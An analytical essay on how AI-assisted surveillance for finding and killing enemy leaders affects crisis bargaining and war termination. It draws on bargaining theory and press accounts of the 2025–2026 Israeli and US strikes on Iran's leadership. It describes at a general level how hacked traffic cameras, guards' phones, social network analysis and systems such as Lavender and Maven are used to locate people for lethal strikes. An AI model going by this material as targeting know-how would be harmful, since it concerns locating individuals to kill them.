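# AI-enabled leadership targeting: its effects on crisis bargaining and on ending wars

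## Why does it matter to peace whether a leader survives?

Leadership targeting, or decapitation, means killing or capturing an adversary's top political or military leaders to change how it fights or what it accepts. States with data fusion software can now find these leaders more easily. The software combines many kinds of surveillance data, such as intercepted calls, camera footage and stolen files, to infer where a person is or will be. The US and Israeli strikes that opened the war with Iran in February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior figures. Brian O'Neill, a former senior US intelligence officer, writes in the Miami Herald's *The war in Iran* that Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu framed the war as an opening for political collapse. The Iranian state held together and had a new supreme leader within little more than a week.

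If the enemy does not collapse, ending the war requires negotiation. The CSIS think-tank report *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* cites Uppsala Conflict Data Program figures showing that 60 percent of wars end in some form of compromise. A negotiated end requires a person or body on each side with authority to commit, which is the ability to accept terms and have its own side carry them out. The enemy must also trust their word. If a strike kills the person who holds this authority, that authority may pass intact to a successor, split among several people, or disappear.

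Crisis bargaining is the exchange of threats and offers between states that may go to war. War termination is the process by which states already at war stop fighting. A war can continue long after its military outcome is settled. Germany could no longer win by mid-1944, as Tuck points out in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, yet it surrendered only in May 1945. The Korean War lasted three years, although both sides had lost any chance of a clear-cut victory within twelve months. Scholars use largely the same theory for both processes, because deciding whether to stop a war is much like deciding whether to start one.

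### The deals that both sides prefer to war

The standard version of that theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why two governments go to war when both lose something by fighting and would do better to agree on the likely result beforehand.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, so B will concede up to 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its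 width is the sum of the costs, here 0.2, which is the value the war would have destroyed.

The result rests on a few fairly weak assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, the prize is divisible, and the leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon doubts that many leaders have enjoyed it, though he thinks Hitler may have. The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes, so they count as high when neither side much wants the prize, even if few people die.

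The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a leadership strike can do. If A kills B's best generals and its chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the bargaining range moves to 0.6–0.8. A can expect better terms, but the range is no wider, so a deal is no easier to reach. If the strike instead leaves A's chances at 0.6 but raises B's cost of fighting on from 0.1 to 0.3, B will concede up to 0.9 and the range doubles in width. This is a serious argument for such strikes, but it assumes that B is still one actor, able to weigh its losses and offer something. Fearon acknowledges that he treats states this way. He leaves out the cases that leadership targeting is about, in which leaders' own gains and losses differ from their country's, though he says he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

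### Why states fight anyway

If a range of better deals always exists, rational governments must have some reason for missing it. One reason is that each government has private information about its own forces and how much it is willing to suffer. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while B, based on what it alone knows, puts its chance at 0.7, then A wants at least 0.5 of what is in dispute and B at least 0.6, so no division satisfies both.

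War can break out even when the two agree about who would win. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost of war is 0.3, and a 40 percent chance that it is only 0.1. If A asks for 0.7, either kind of B will give way, so A gets 0.7. If A asks for 0.9, only the B with the higher cost gives way, so A gets 0.9 with probability 0.6 and a war worth 0.5 to it with probability 0.4, an average of 0.74. A rational A therefore asks for 0.9 and accepts a 40 percent risk of a war that neither side wants.

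B could tell A that it will fight, but a B that was unwilling to fight would say the same. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A can trust an action that a bluffer would find too expensive, such as mobilising an army, but such actions bring war closer. Once war begins, the fighting provides the missing information. As CSIS researchers describe the theory, both sides keep revising their view of their relative strength as the war goes on, and a settlement comes to reflect that view.

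The other main reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. In many bargaining problems repetition helps, because a cheat expects punishment in the next round, but here the victim is dead and cannot punish the cheat. The comparison fits a leader whom the enemy can locate at will better than it fits a state, because a single betrayal seldom destroys a state.

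In Fearon's model, the gunslingers' problem arises when there is an advantage to attacking first. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.5 if B did, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of the disputed good. A will then refrain from attacking only if it gets more than 0.65 of the good, and B only if A gets less than 0.6. There are still deals that both sides prefer to war, but under any of them at least one side would do better by attacking first.

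The commitment problem also arises when power is shifting. If A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 once it has rearmed, A will later be able to demand the whole prize, since B would then concede up to 0.9 + 0.1. B can foresee this whatever A offers today. Fearon argues that B attacks early because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, and that this can happen with no misunderstanding on either side. Ceasefires raise the same worry, since they give both armies time to recover. Dan Reiter, a political scientist who studies how wars end, explains on Rorotoko, a site where scholars discuss their books, that a side which expects its enemy to wait and attack again may ignore the costs of war and hold out for total victory.

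Fearon allows a third reason, indivisible stakes, but gives it less weight. Two princes cannot share one throne, for example. But governments can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or even draw lots, and he suspects that domestic politics is the obstacle when they don't. Robert Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war for the throne. A lottery with the same odds would avoid the fighting, but the loser could still go to war, and both sides know it. The same problem arises with a leader's life, which looks indivisible but allows intermediate outcomes such as exile, amnesty or retirement under guard. These are hard to accept because the enemy might not honour them.

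### A threat needs an assurance

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained why that doubt matters. The warning "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he also hears an implied "if you stop I won't". If he expects to be shot either way, he may as well keep walking. The implied promise not to carry out the threat if the other side complies is called the assurance. Schelling made the same point about offers of amnesty or safe passage to rebels, which have to be credible before anyone surrenders.

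An assurance is easier to believe when the threat is meant to keep an enemy from acting, because each day that the enemy stays put and nobody shoots is evidence that the promise will be kept. Assurances are harder to believe when the threat is meant to make the enemy do something, which Schelling called compellence. If A says "move back a mile and I won't shoot", B has to wonder whether A will then want a second mile. Nearly all demands made to end a war, such as demands to withdraw, disarm or give up a weapons programme, are compellent.

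*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a more recent book on coercion, treats this as a general dilemma, because the steps that make a threat severe and believable also undermine the assurance. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers show that he made concessions over his weapons programmes in the 1990s but stopped once he concluded that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Libya, by contrast, agreed to give up its weapons programmes in 2003. Muammar Qaddafi suspected that the United States and Britain would attack even if he disarmed, and they took many months to persuade him otherwise, partly by excluding spoilers, parties who try to stop or break a settlement.

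Rebels killed Qaddafi in 2011, after a NATO air campaign against his forces. Iran still accepted a similar bargain in 2015, agreeing to limits on its nuclear programme, so a bad precedent does not make assurance impossible. However, the assurances in these cases mostly concerned sanctions and invasion. A government can visibly lift an embargo or withdraw an army, but it cannot give back its knowledge of where a leader sleeps.

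Schelling also retells a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to make him reveal where some money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because a man with his throat cut can't tell them anything, and everyone present knows it. Similarly, a state that kills a leader gets no concession from that leader. The killing can still frighten the successor into conceding, but Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence coerces only if the victim can avoid it by accommodation, so the successor has to believe that a deal will keep him alive.

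### Who can surrender?

A leader also has to be able to deliver a settlement. Paul Kecskemeti, a RAND Corporation researcher, studied four surrenders of the Second World War in his 1958 book *Strategic Surrender*. According to a review of the same title by the science writer Michael Amrine (1958), Kecskemeti held that in a surrender "winner and loser agree to dispense with a last round of fighting". Even a beaten army can still inflict losses in that last round, so the loser has something to bargain with. A winner that refuses all dealings with the enemy government and waits for it to fall is in effect hoping for a power vacuum, in which nobody has the authority to surrender.

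The Allies came close to that position in January 1943, when they adopted unconditional surrender at Casablanca. Junichiro Shoji, in *The Japanese Termination of War in WW II*, judges that the policy made the war far harder to end. Hew Strachan (2026), in *How Do Wars End*, writes that Roosevelt and Churchill adopted it to placate Stalin, who might otherwise have made a separate peace with Germany. Within months they made an exception for Italy, dealing with its king and his prime minister, Pietro Badoglio, whose forces they hoped to use.

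Japan is the clearest example of what an authority does in ending a war. The National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* divides its surrender into two steps. Someone with legitimate authority had to decide, and then the armed forces had to comply. The army had defied governments for at least fifteen years and was a veto player, a faction whose agreement a deal needs in order to hold. By June 1945 the cabinet had narrowed its war aims to defending the homeland and preserving the "national polity", which in effect meant the imperial system. In August Japan accepted surrender terms conditionally. The American reply placed the emperor's authority under the Allied commander, which implied that he would keep his throne, and the Japanese government split over whether to trust it. Shoji describes how a telegram from the Japanese minister in Sweden, based on press reports there, helped to persuade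 waverers that Washington had granted the essential point. When the army minister, Korechika Anami, objected, Hirohito told him: "Do not worry, Anami, I have conclusive proof."

So one man, Emperor Hirohito, received the assurance, believed it and told the army to stop. Historians still argue over how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet declaration of war counted in his decision. But if an American strike had killed him that July, it is hard to say who else could have given the army that order.

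Germany in 1945 is a counterexample to the view that leaders should always be spared. Hitler had the authority to surrender but no intention of doing so, and in March he ordered the destruction of his own country's assets. Germany surrendered after his death, under the caretaker government of Admiral Karl Dönitz. German forces still obeyed Dönitz well enough to keep fighting in the east while surrendering readily in the west. Kecskemeti estimates that two and a half to three million German soldiers and civilians escaped the Russian advance in that time. Hitler's death helped end the war because his successor wanted to stop fighting and could make others stop.

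Fred Iklé, another RAND researcher, took up the problem in *Every War Must End* (1971). His main conclusion, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), was that leaders who take a country into war owe it a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending the war on favourable terms. Such diplomacy requires someone on the losing side with the authority to accept the terms, but Iklé was sceptical of the people who hold that authority. The Kirkus Reviews notice of his book (1971) mentions that a leader's sense of reality seems to shrink when he faces abject surrender, so he may be slow to see that he should stop the war.

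A strike on such a person could therefore help or hurt the chances of peace, and theory alone cannot settle which. O'Neill concludes from recent research that the enemy may become more willing to bargain, less able to negotiate, or more determined to fight. Where one side can find the other's leaders more or less at will, the effect depends on three things. The first is whether the assurance is still credible when the side giving it keeps the means to kill. The second is whether talks are safe when negotiators have to travel, meet and stay in touch with their capitals, all of which makes them easier to find. The third is whether there is still someone whose acceptance of terms the soldiers and allies on that side will honour.

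## How does AI help to find leaders, and how cheap has it become?

Neither the United States nor Israel publishes its methods for finding people. Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from officials who spoke anonymously to newspapers, and some of them had reason to make it sound powerful. A few former officials and researchers have spoken under their own names, and their accounts support the general outline better than the details.

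An air strike on a leader requires planners to predict where the leader will be when the weapons arrive. On 28 February 2026, Israeli jets flew for about two hours before their missiles hit Ali Khamenei's compound in Tehran, so the planners had to know before takeoff where he and his advisers would be that morning. Much of the work is learning a few people's habits well enough to make such predictions.

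### What the software searches

Leaders often reveal little about where they are. During Israel's 12-day war against Iran in June 2025, Iran's senior officials and commanders did not carry phones, but their guards and drivers did, as Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian government official, explains in The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*. Some guards posted on social media. Khamenei had ordered large bodyguard contingents because he feared assassinations, which gave Israel more people to follow. An Israeli defence official called the number of guards "a weakness that we imposed on them".

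Israel had also hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, according to two unnamed people cited in The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times. One camera near Khamenei's offices showed where the guards of senior officials liked to park. Software then added details to a file on each guard, such as his address, hours of duty, route to work and the person he usually protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life". Once they know it, they can learn something about an official when his guard turns up at an odd hour.

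Governments make their leaders easier to find when they watch their own citizens. Many cameras have poor security, and newer models can send out a digital description of a face along with the picture, according to researchers in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. If a state installs such cameras to identify dissidents, anyone who breaks in can also use them to search for people. Iran also routed its internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut the country off. As a result, the messages of officials' guards, advisers and relatives passed through the same hubs, according to a former Western intelligence official in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, a reprint from the Washington Post. Israeli officials add that Unit 8200, the military's cyber and eavesdropping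 unit, broke into databases where Iran's security forces listed emergency headquarters and fallback sites for leaders.

Israel's foreign intelligence agency, the Mossad, also recruits people inside Iran. An insider can report things that cameras don't record, such as a change of plan.

All this produces far more than analysts can read. The Financial Times account describes one technique, social network analysis, which maps the contacts between people. Someone with an unusual number of contacts may be more important than their title suggests. Israel applied the technique to billions of data points to find such people and pick new targets. The Israeli officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer describe a newer, classified AI platform that searches the data taken from Iran for clues to where leaders are and how they behave. They rank it among the most consequential espionage advances of the past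 decade.

Raz Zimmt, an Iran researcher who once served in Unit 8200, supports part of this account on the record, saying AI let Israel use data that was "always available but was previously impossible to process". Neither he nor the officials gave an error rate or an example of a leader whom analysts would have missed without the platform.

The practice is older than the 2026 war. An unnamed Israeli intelligence officer in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) says that in October 2024 Israel began using AI to sift data for the June 2025 attack. His own task was to compile a list of Iranian generals, including where they worked and spent their free time.

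Israel had already used AI in Gaza to choose targets. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, describes a system called the Gospel, which proposed buildings to strike, and another called Lavender, which proposed people. Lavender's list at one point held 37,000 potential targets, most of them suspected junior militants. One operator recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, and another officer found killing easier because "the machine did it coldly". Lavender was used to guess who was a militant, whereas a head of state's identity is known and the problem is predicting where he will be. Heads of state are also few enough to allow slower checks. In Khamenei's case, according to the Financial Times account, Israeli doctrine required two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that he was there and who was with him.

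### The morning of 28 February

Israel could have tried to kill Khamenei sooner. The Israeli officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer say their services had monitored his almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers, whom they called the Group of Five, for much of the previous year. They say Israel considered bombing the group before the war of June 2025, but had agreed with the United States to put Iran's nuclear programme first. A former US official cited in The Irish Times' *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, says the United States learned from that war how Khamenei and the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, moved and communicated under pressure.

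The two governments had meant to open the 2026 war at night. According to the New York Times, the CIA learned that top officials would gather at the leadership compound on Saturday morning and that Khamenei would be on the site, and told Israel. The Israeli officials say that the Iranians had planned the meeting for the evening and moved it to the morning, and that Israel found out. The versions are compatible, though each makes its own side's intelligence service look good. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), relying on one unnamed person, also reports that the intelligence changed the hour of the attack.

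Those details come from anonymous officials, some of whom may have spoken to more than one newspaper. A little is on the record. General Dan Caine, chair of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the strike came in daylight because of a "trigger event" and that US intelligence had helped. The Israeli military said attacking in the morning rather than at night had given it tactical surprise.

That morning, hacked cameras and phone networks showed officials on their way to the meeting, according to the Financial Times. Two people told the paper that the Americans also had a human source, which they considered more concrete. Israel disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers nearby so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. The missiles landed at about 9.40. Khamenei was above ground with members of his family, in a different building from his security chiefs.

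Khamenei's killing may have needed AI the least of those that officials credit to Israel's new methods. He was 86, did not live in hiding and had spoken in public about being killed. One person in the Financial Times account said he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached, but he was in neither. His advisers met in central Tehran after the largest US military build-up in the region for two decades. "Nobody can explain it," an Israeli security official said. Software may well have helped sort the data on his guards, but a state with a good informant and aircraft within range could probably have killed him without it.

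### Fixed costs and the cost of the next target

In a simple model, a campaign has a fixed cost F for spies, hacked networks and control of the air, plus a cost c for finding and hitting each person. If the campaign kills n people, the average cost per person is F/n + c. With invented figures of 1,000 for F and 20 for c, ten targets cost 120 each and 250 targets cost 24 each. If software cuts c to 5, those averages fall to 105 and 9. Cheaper analysis therefore does little for a state that wants to kill one man, but a great deal for one that already has access and wants to go on to his successors and their deputies.

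Israel's strikes on Iran required an enormous amount of preparation. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, traces it to 2001, when Ariel Sharon, then prime minister, told the agency's chief to make Iran his target. The cyber intrusions that now provide intelligence for the strikes mostly followed an exchange of cyberattacks about five years ago. The Mossad and the military then spent at least three years preparing the attack of June 2025, according to a former intelligence officer. Israeli agents smuggled weapons into Iran and placed them near its air defences. Israeli officials told ProPublica that the agents' raids allowed the air force to fly wave after wave of bombing runs without losing an aircraft. In *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, rates the campaign as the most complex and ambitious air offensive Israel has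 ever undertaken. None of these accounts gives a reason to think that AI made the preparation cheap.

Each additional target does seem to take less work to find. Tracking one person used to require laborious visual confirmation and weeding out false sightings, but according to the Financial Times, Israel's algorithms have automated that work. The best evidence from the war itself is the Israeli military's count, which by late March 2026 listed more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the strike on Khamenei, or about nine a day. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel killed at least 30 senior commanders, or between two and three a day.

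In 2025 Israeli planners aimed to hit 20 to 25 people in the opening minutes because they assumed that the survivors would be more careful and much harder to find. The Americans and Israelis expected the same of Khamenei in 2026. If the count is roughly right, hiding protected Iran's officials less than the planners had feared.

The comparison is loose, though. The count comes from one side in the war, and the published figure doesn't include a definition of "senior", while the figure for 2025 covers only commanders. One bomb on a headquarters can also kill many officials without anyone having to track each of them. And once Israel had crippled Iran's air defences, its drones patrolled constantly, which made it easier to hit anyone, whether an algorithm or an informant had found them.

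Figures for targets of all kinds are more dramatic. The US military's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, combines imagery and other intelligence and proposes targets. Vision of Humanity reports that 20 soldiers using it in an exercise handled a workload that took about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026) reports an allegation by Iran's envoy to the United Nations that the US military used AI from Palantir and Anthropic to select some 2,000 targets in four days. Israel struck Iran around 18,000 times in 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Inteligence Chief Shlomi Binder's crusade to block Iran from getting nukes* credits military intelligence with the information for well over 90 percent of those strikes. But most of these targets were presumably buildings, launchers and other equipment, so the savings in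 labor may not carry over to finding a person who changes their routine to hide.

### How much credit does AI deserve?

Israeli officials also say that they redirected missiles in flight in June 2025 as their targets moved. They cite the case of Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force. A former senior officer says that Israel adjusted the strike as Hajizadeh went from an office to a nearby apartment. But The New York Times had reported that he died with other commanders in a bunker where he had taken refuge, and the Euronews report also says that the head of the missile programme died in an underground bunker. At least one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete. If the missiles did change course, that shows only that Israel had fresh information, which could have come from a person or a phone, and weapons that could take new instructions.

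Israelis and Iranians both have reasons to emphasize the technology's role. An Israeli official who credits software draws attention away from informants who may still be in place, and may also frighten the next target. Ahmad Vahidi, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard general, said after the June war that the enemy got most of its intelligence through technology, satellites and electronic data, a less embarrassing explanation than treason. But Mostafa Hashemi Taba, a former Iranian vice president, said that infiltration had reached the "highest echelons of our decision-making".

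According to the published evidence, spies, hacked networks and air power made the campaign possible. AI's most plausible contribution was letting Israel track hundreds of officials at once, using data that its analysts could not have read in time. The targets' own carelessness also helped, above all on 28 February. Nobody outside the intelligence services can estimate each factor's share, and shares may not be meaningful for a strike that needed all the factors at once.

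### How leaders hide

An attacker can find a leader and still fail to kill him. On 16 June 2025 Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet under a mountainside in Tehran. The president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and the other members came in separate cars and without phones. Israeli jets dropped six bombs on the entrances soon after the meeting began. The blasts killed several guards, but everyone in the bunker survived, and the president dug a way out through the debris with his hands.

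Iranian investigators concluded that the guards' phones had led the Israelis to the council meeting. Iran had banned smartphones for many officials in sensitive jobs after Israel detonated explosives in thousands of pagers belonging to the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2024, but the ban did not cover the officials' guards. Iran extended the ban to the guards after the first day of the June war, but within days someone took a phone to the meeting. Israeli officials say the tighter rules set them back only temporarily, because guards check their phones as soon as their shifts end.

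In early March 2026 Israel bombed the Qom headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, expecting dozens of members to be there. The members had met online instead, and none were hurt. An Israeli defence official said the aim was only to stop the meeting.

Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza whom Israel held responsible for the attack of 7 October 2023, evaded Israeli forces for a year. Gaza is small, and Israel controlled its airspace, had troops on the ground and could use Lavender and other intelligence tools. Sinwar kept off phones, sent messages by courier and spent much of the time in tunnels. Israeli soldiers killed him in Rafah in October 2024 after a patrol came upon him by chance. Hassan Nasrallah, Hezbollah's leader, hid in underground bunkers for years and survived several attempts on his life, but Israel killed him in September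 2024 by dropping as many as 80 bombs on his hideout in Beirut.

The hardest test so far is the search for Khamenei's son Mojtaba. He was in the compound on 28 February and survived with serious injuries, partly because he had stepped into a garden. Since becoming supreme leader in March he has apparently avoided electronic devices, as Sinwar did. By the end of July he had not touched a phone, laptop or radio for nearly 150 days, according to a Times of London report summarised in Israel Hayom's *The hunt for Iran's hidden Supreme Leader* (2026). The Saudi newspaper Okaz, citing the same report, says intermediaries are thought to carry his messages on paper, along a chain in which nobody knows both the sender and the final recipient. Newswav's *Mojtaba Khamenei commands Iran via secret "human chain" of handwritten letters*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that Revolutionary Guard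 commanders stay away from him in case Israel follows them. The CIA and the Mossad have had to rely on human sources instead.

Avner Avraham, a former Mossad agent, told the Times that even a voice recording of Iran's supreme leader could reveal the device that made it and perhaps the place. In late August, Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*, reported that Iranians had still neither seen nor heard him. In December his foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, attributed his absence to security concerns and said that he too had not yet met him in person, according to Kommersant's *Власти Ирана объяснили, почему Хаменеи не появляется на публике* (2026). Television presenters read out his addresses.

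Mojtaba Khamenei may be alive because his enemies cannot find him, or because they no longer want to kill him. A former senior US intelligence official told the Times that "we have probably killed enough Iranian leaders for now". Either way, he avoids everything electronic, which deprives the software of most of its data but forces him to rule through handwritten letters.

### Who else could do this?

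Enrique Dans writes for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, that only the United States and Israel run campaigns of this kind today. The United States also captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Dans expects the capability to spread because much of the technology is commercial. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that smaller states can now license a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, for military work instead of paying to build one. It adds that openly available models also help armed groups.

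Licensed software may lack some capabilities. NATO signed a contract for its own version of Maven in March 2025, but the version that Ukraine used left out sensitive information and the most advanced US capabilities, according to Vision of Humanity. The software also needs stolen data to search, and several governments and armed groups can steal some of it. Hamas hacked Israeli cameras before October 2023, and Russia has hacked cameras in Ukraine. Iran watched the results of its missile strikes through cameras in Jerusalem in 2025, and Israeli prosecutors say that it bribed Israelis to map a prominent politician's jogging route. In October 2026 Iran's supreme leader called for greater use of AI in the country's security (The National, *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security*, 2026).

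Iran lacks a reliable way to hit the person it has found. Control of another country's airspace will remain rare, but a state can sometimes strike without it. Israel killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran in 2024 with a bomb in a guesthouse bedroom. In June 2025 Ukraine used cheap drones that it had smuggled into Russia to destroy or damage what Ukrainian officials said was nearly a third of Russia's strategic bombers. A government with good agents, licensed software and an enemy next door could probably threaten a few leaders some of the time. Killing them by the hundred, as Israel did in March 2026, would also take air power and years of access.

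Some states already treat their own cameras as a danger. Russian security services had to shut down parts of a surveillance system, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *الذكاء الاصطناعي.. مخاوف استغلال كاميرات المراقبة المرورية للتجسس*, a Financial Times report in Arabic on fears that spies could exploit traffic cameras (Srivastava and Miller, 2026).

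## How does being easy to find change what a leader will accept?

Mojtaba Khamenei rules by handwritten letter because he expects to die if his enemies find him. The basic bargaining model counts the money and territory a country can lose in a war, but not the risk that its leader will be killed. If A's chance of winning is p = 0.6 and war costs each side c = 0.1, A wants at least p − c = 0.5 of the prize and B will concede up to p + c = 0.7.

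One more term puts the leader's life into the sum. The extension here is an illustration made for the purpose and doesn't come from the literature, and its numbers are invented. Suppose one man decides for B. He shares his country's gains and losses, and he also values his own survival at L, measured in the same units as the prize. He dies with probability q_w if the war goes on and with probability q_d after a deal. Fighting is then worth 1 − p − c − q_w L to him, and a deal that gives A the share x is worth 1 − x − q_d L. He prefers the deal as long as

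x ≤ p + c + (q_w − q_d)L

Only the difference between the two risks matters. Suppose L is 0.4, meaning the leader would give up 40 percent of the prize to escape certain death.

| The leader's position | q_w | q_d | Most he will concede | Deals both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find, safe after a deal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Easy to find, safe after a deal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
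| Easy to find, in as much danger after a deal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Hidden during the war, exposed by a deal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 only |

Better surveillance gains A a lot if a deal makes the leader completely safe. Raising his risk of death in war from 0.1 to 0.5 then raises the most he will concede from 0.74 to 0.90. If A can kill him just as easily after a deal, the threat to his life gains A nothing, and his limit is 0.70, the same as for a leader nobody is hunting. If he is safer in hiding than after signing a deal, his limit falls to 0.50, which is also the least A will accept, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point.

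Better tracking software can put a leader in any of these rows. It raises q_w while the war lasts, and it also raises q_d unless something stops the other side from using it after the war.

### What leaders stand to lose

Scholars studied leaders' private stakes well before software made leaders easier to find. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000), a book centred on the First World War, that leaders consider what will happen to them at home after a defeat. Rulers of partly repressive regimes can expect exile, prison or death even after a minor defeat. A catastrophic defeat would hardly leave them worse off, so when the war goes badly they fight on and hope for a victory. Such a ruler has a high q_d because of the threat from his own countrymen, so even a sincere enemy promise to spare him would give him little reason to sign.

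In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1 and weighs the gains and risks of war as his country does. A general who would gain power from a victory has a bias above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have one below 1. If both leaders are unbiased and agreements are binding, some payment between the countries will always prevent war.

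Their formulas show how fear might do the same. Suppose countries A and B have equal wealth and equal chances of winning a war. War destroys 5 percent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes another 40 percent of the loser's. If A's leader has a bias of 3, meaning he counts gains three times as heavily as losses, he will want at least 11.7 percent of B's wealth to stay at peace. An unbiased leader of B would pay no more than 5 percent, so they fight. But if B's leader has a bias of 0.5, meaning he counts losses twice as heavily as gains, he will pay up to 15 percent and they can settle.

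I think this is the neatest version of the case for hunting leaders, since a leader's fear of being killed should work at least as well as fear of losing office. But the argument holds only if the payment secures peace. Jackson and Morelli separately consider treaties that nobody can enforce, and in that case even two unbiased countries may go to war.

The model also suggests a risk in killing a leader rather than frighten him, because his country may replace him with someone biased towards war. A country can gain from having a leader who is somewhat keen on war, because such a leader gets better terms. In the model, when two countries choose their leaders with this in mind, at least one picks a biased leader. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to a ruler who stays in office for a long time, concludes that a country able to select its leader will always select one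 biased towards war. Real successions are messier, and the people who choose may care more about their own positions than about terms, but killing the leader does give them the opportunity to choose a biased successor.

### Why the promise not to kill is hard to believe

The fewer resources an attacker needs for its next strike, the less reason it has to spare a leader who has signed an agreement. Theorists of coercion have often taken for granted the assurance that a target who complies will be spared. They reason that carrying out a threat takes resources, which an attacker won't spend once it has what it wanted. That argument is good for invasions but weaker for a strike on one person, when the attacker has long since paid for the spies, hacked networks and aircraft.

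The attacker still has a reason to spare a leader who has signed a deal if a capable successor would tear it up and go back to war. Fearon's gunslingers lacked this protection, because a man shot in the back had nobody to act for him. So a leader with a strong deputy should be safer after a deal than a leader nobody can replace, at least from an enemy that wants the deal to last.

Reid Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) explains why targets disbelieve promises that they won't be punished if they comply. Six days after the strike on Ali Khamenei, in Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar’s take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), he described the target's reasoning: "I am damned if I do and damned if I don't." He said that in the cases he studied, breakthroughs tended to come when the assurance became more believable, and seldom because the threat did.

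Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer who means to keep his word may still end up punishing a target that complied. One is that the coercer has more than one complaint. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected the sanctions over apartheid to stay in place whatever they did about the bomb. A leader whom the enemy wants dead for his nuclear programme, his missiles and his allied militias has the same reason to expect punishment if he gives up only the nuclear programme.

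Several states may also be able to kill him, and one state's promise doesn't bind the rest. Suppose a leader thinks that after a deal the United States would kill him with probability 0.1 and Israel, deciding on its own, with probability 0.5. His chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so his risk of being killed after a deal, q_d, is 0.55. If his risk in war is 0.5, he will concede only 0.68, slightly less than he would if nobody were hunting him. Even an American promise he fully trusted would raise his limit only to 0.70.

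The coercer may also learn something from the concession that makes it want more. Pauly makes this point about weapons programmes, where admitting one secret invites questions about others. A hunted leader has a more immediate worry, because to carry out a deal he has to give orders, hold meetings and receive visitors, all of which produce data the other side can search to find him. For weapons programmes, Pauly suggests that the coercer show how much it already knows, so that the target has less to lose by confessing. Showing a leader that the coercer already knows where he sleeps is unlikely to reassure him in the same way.

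Some concessions also leave a leader less protected. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) examines bargaining over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. For a leader, these would include air defences, missiles and loyal troops. Suppose that his risk of death after a deal is half the share he gives up, so that conceding 0.6 means a risk of 0.3. With q_w at 0.5, the most he will concede falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

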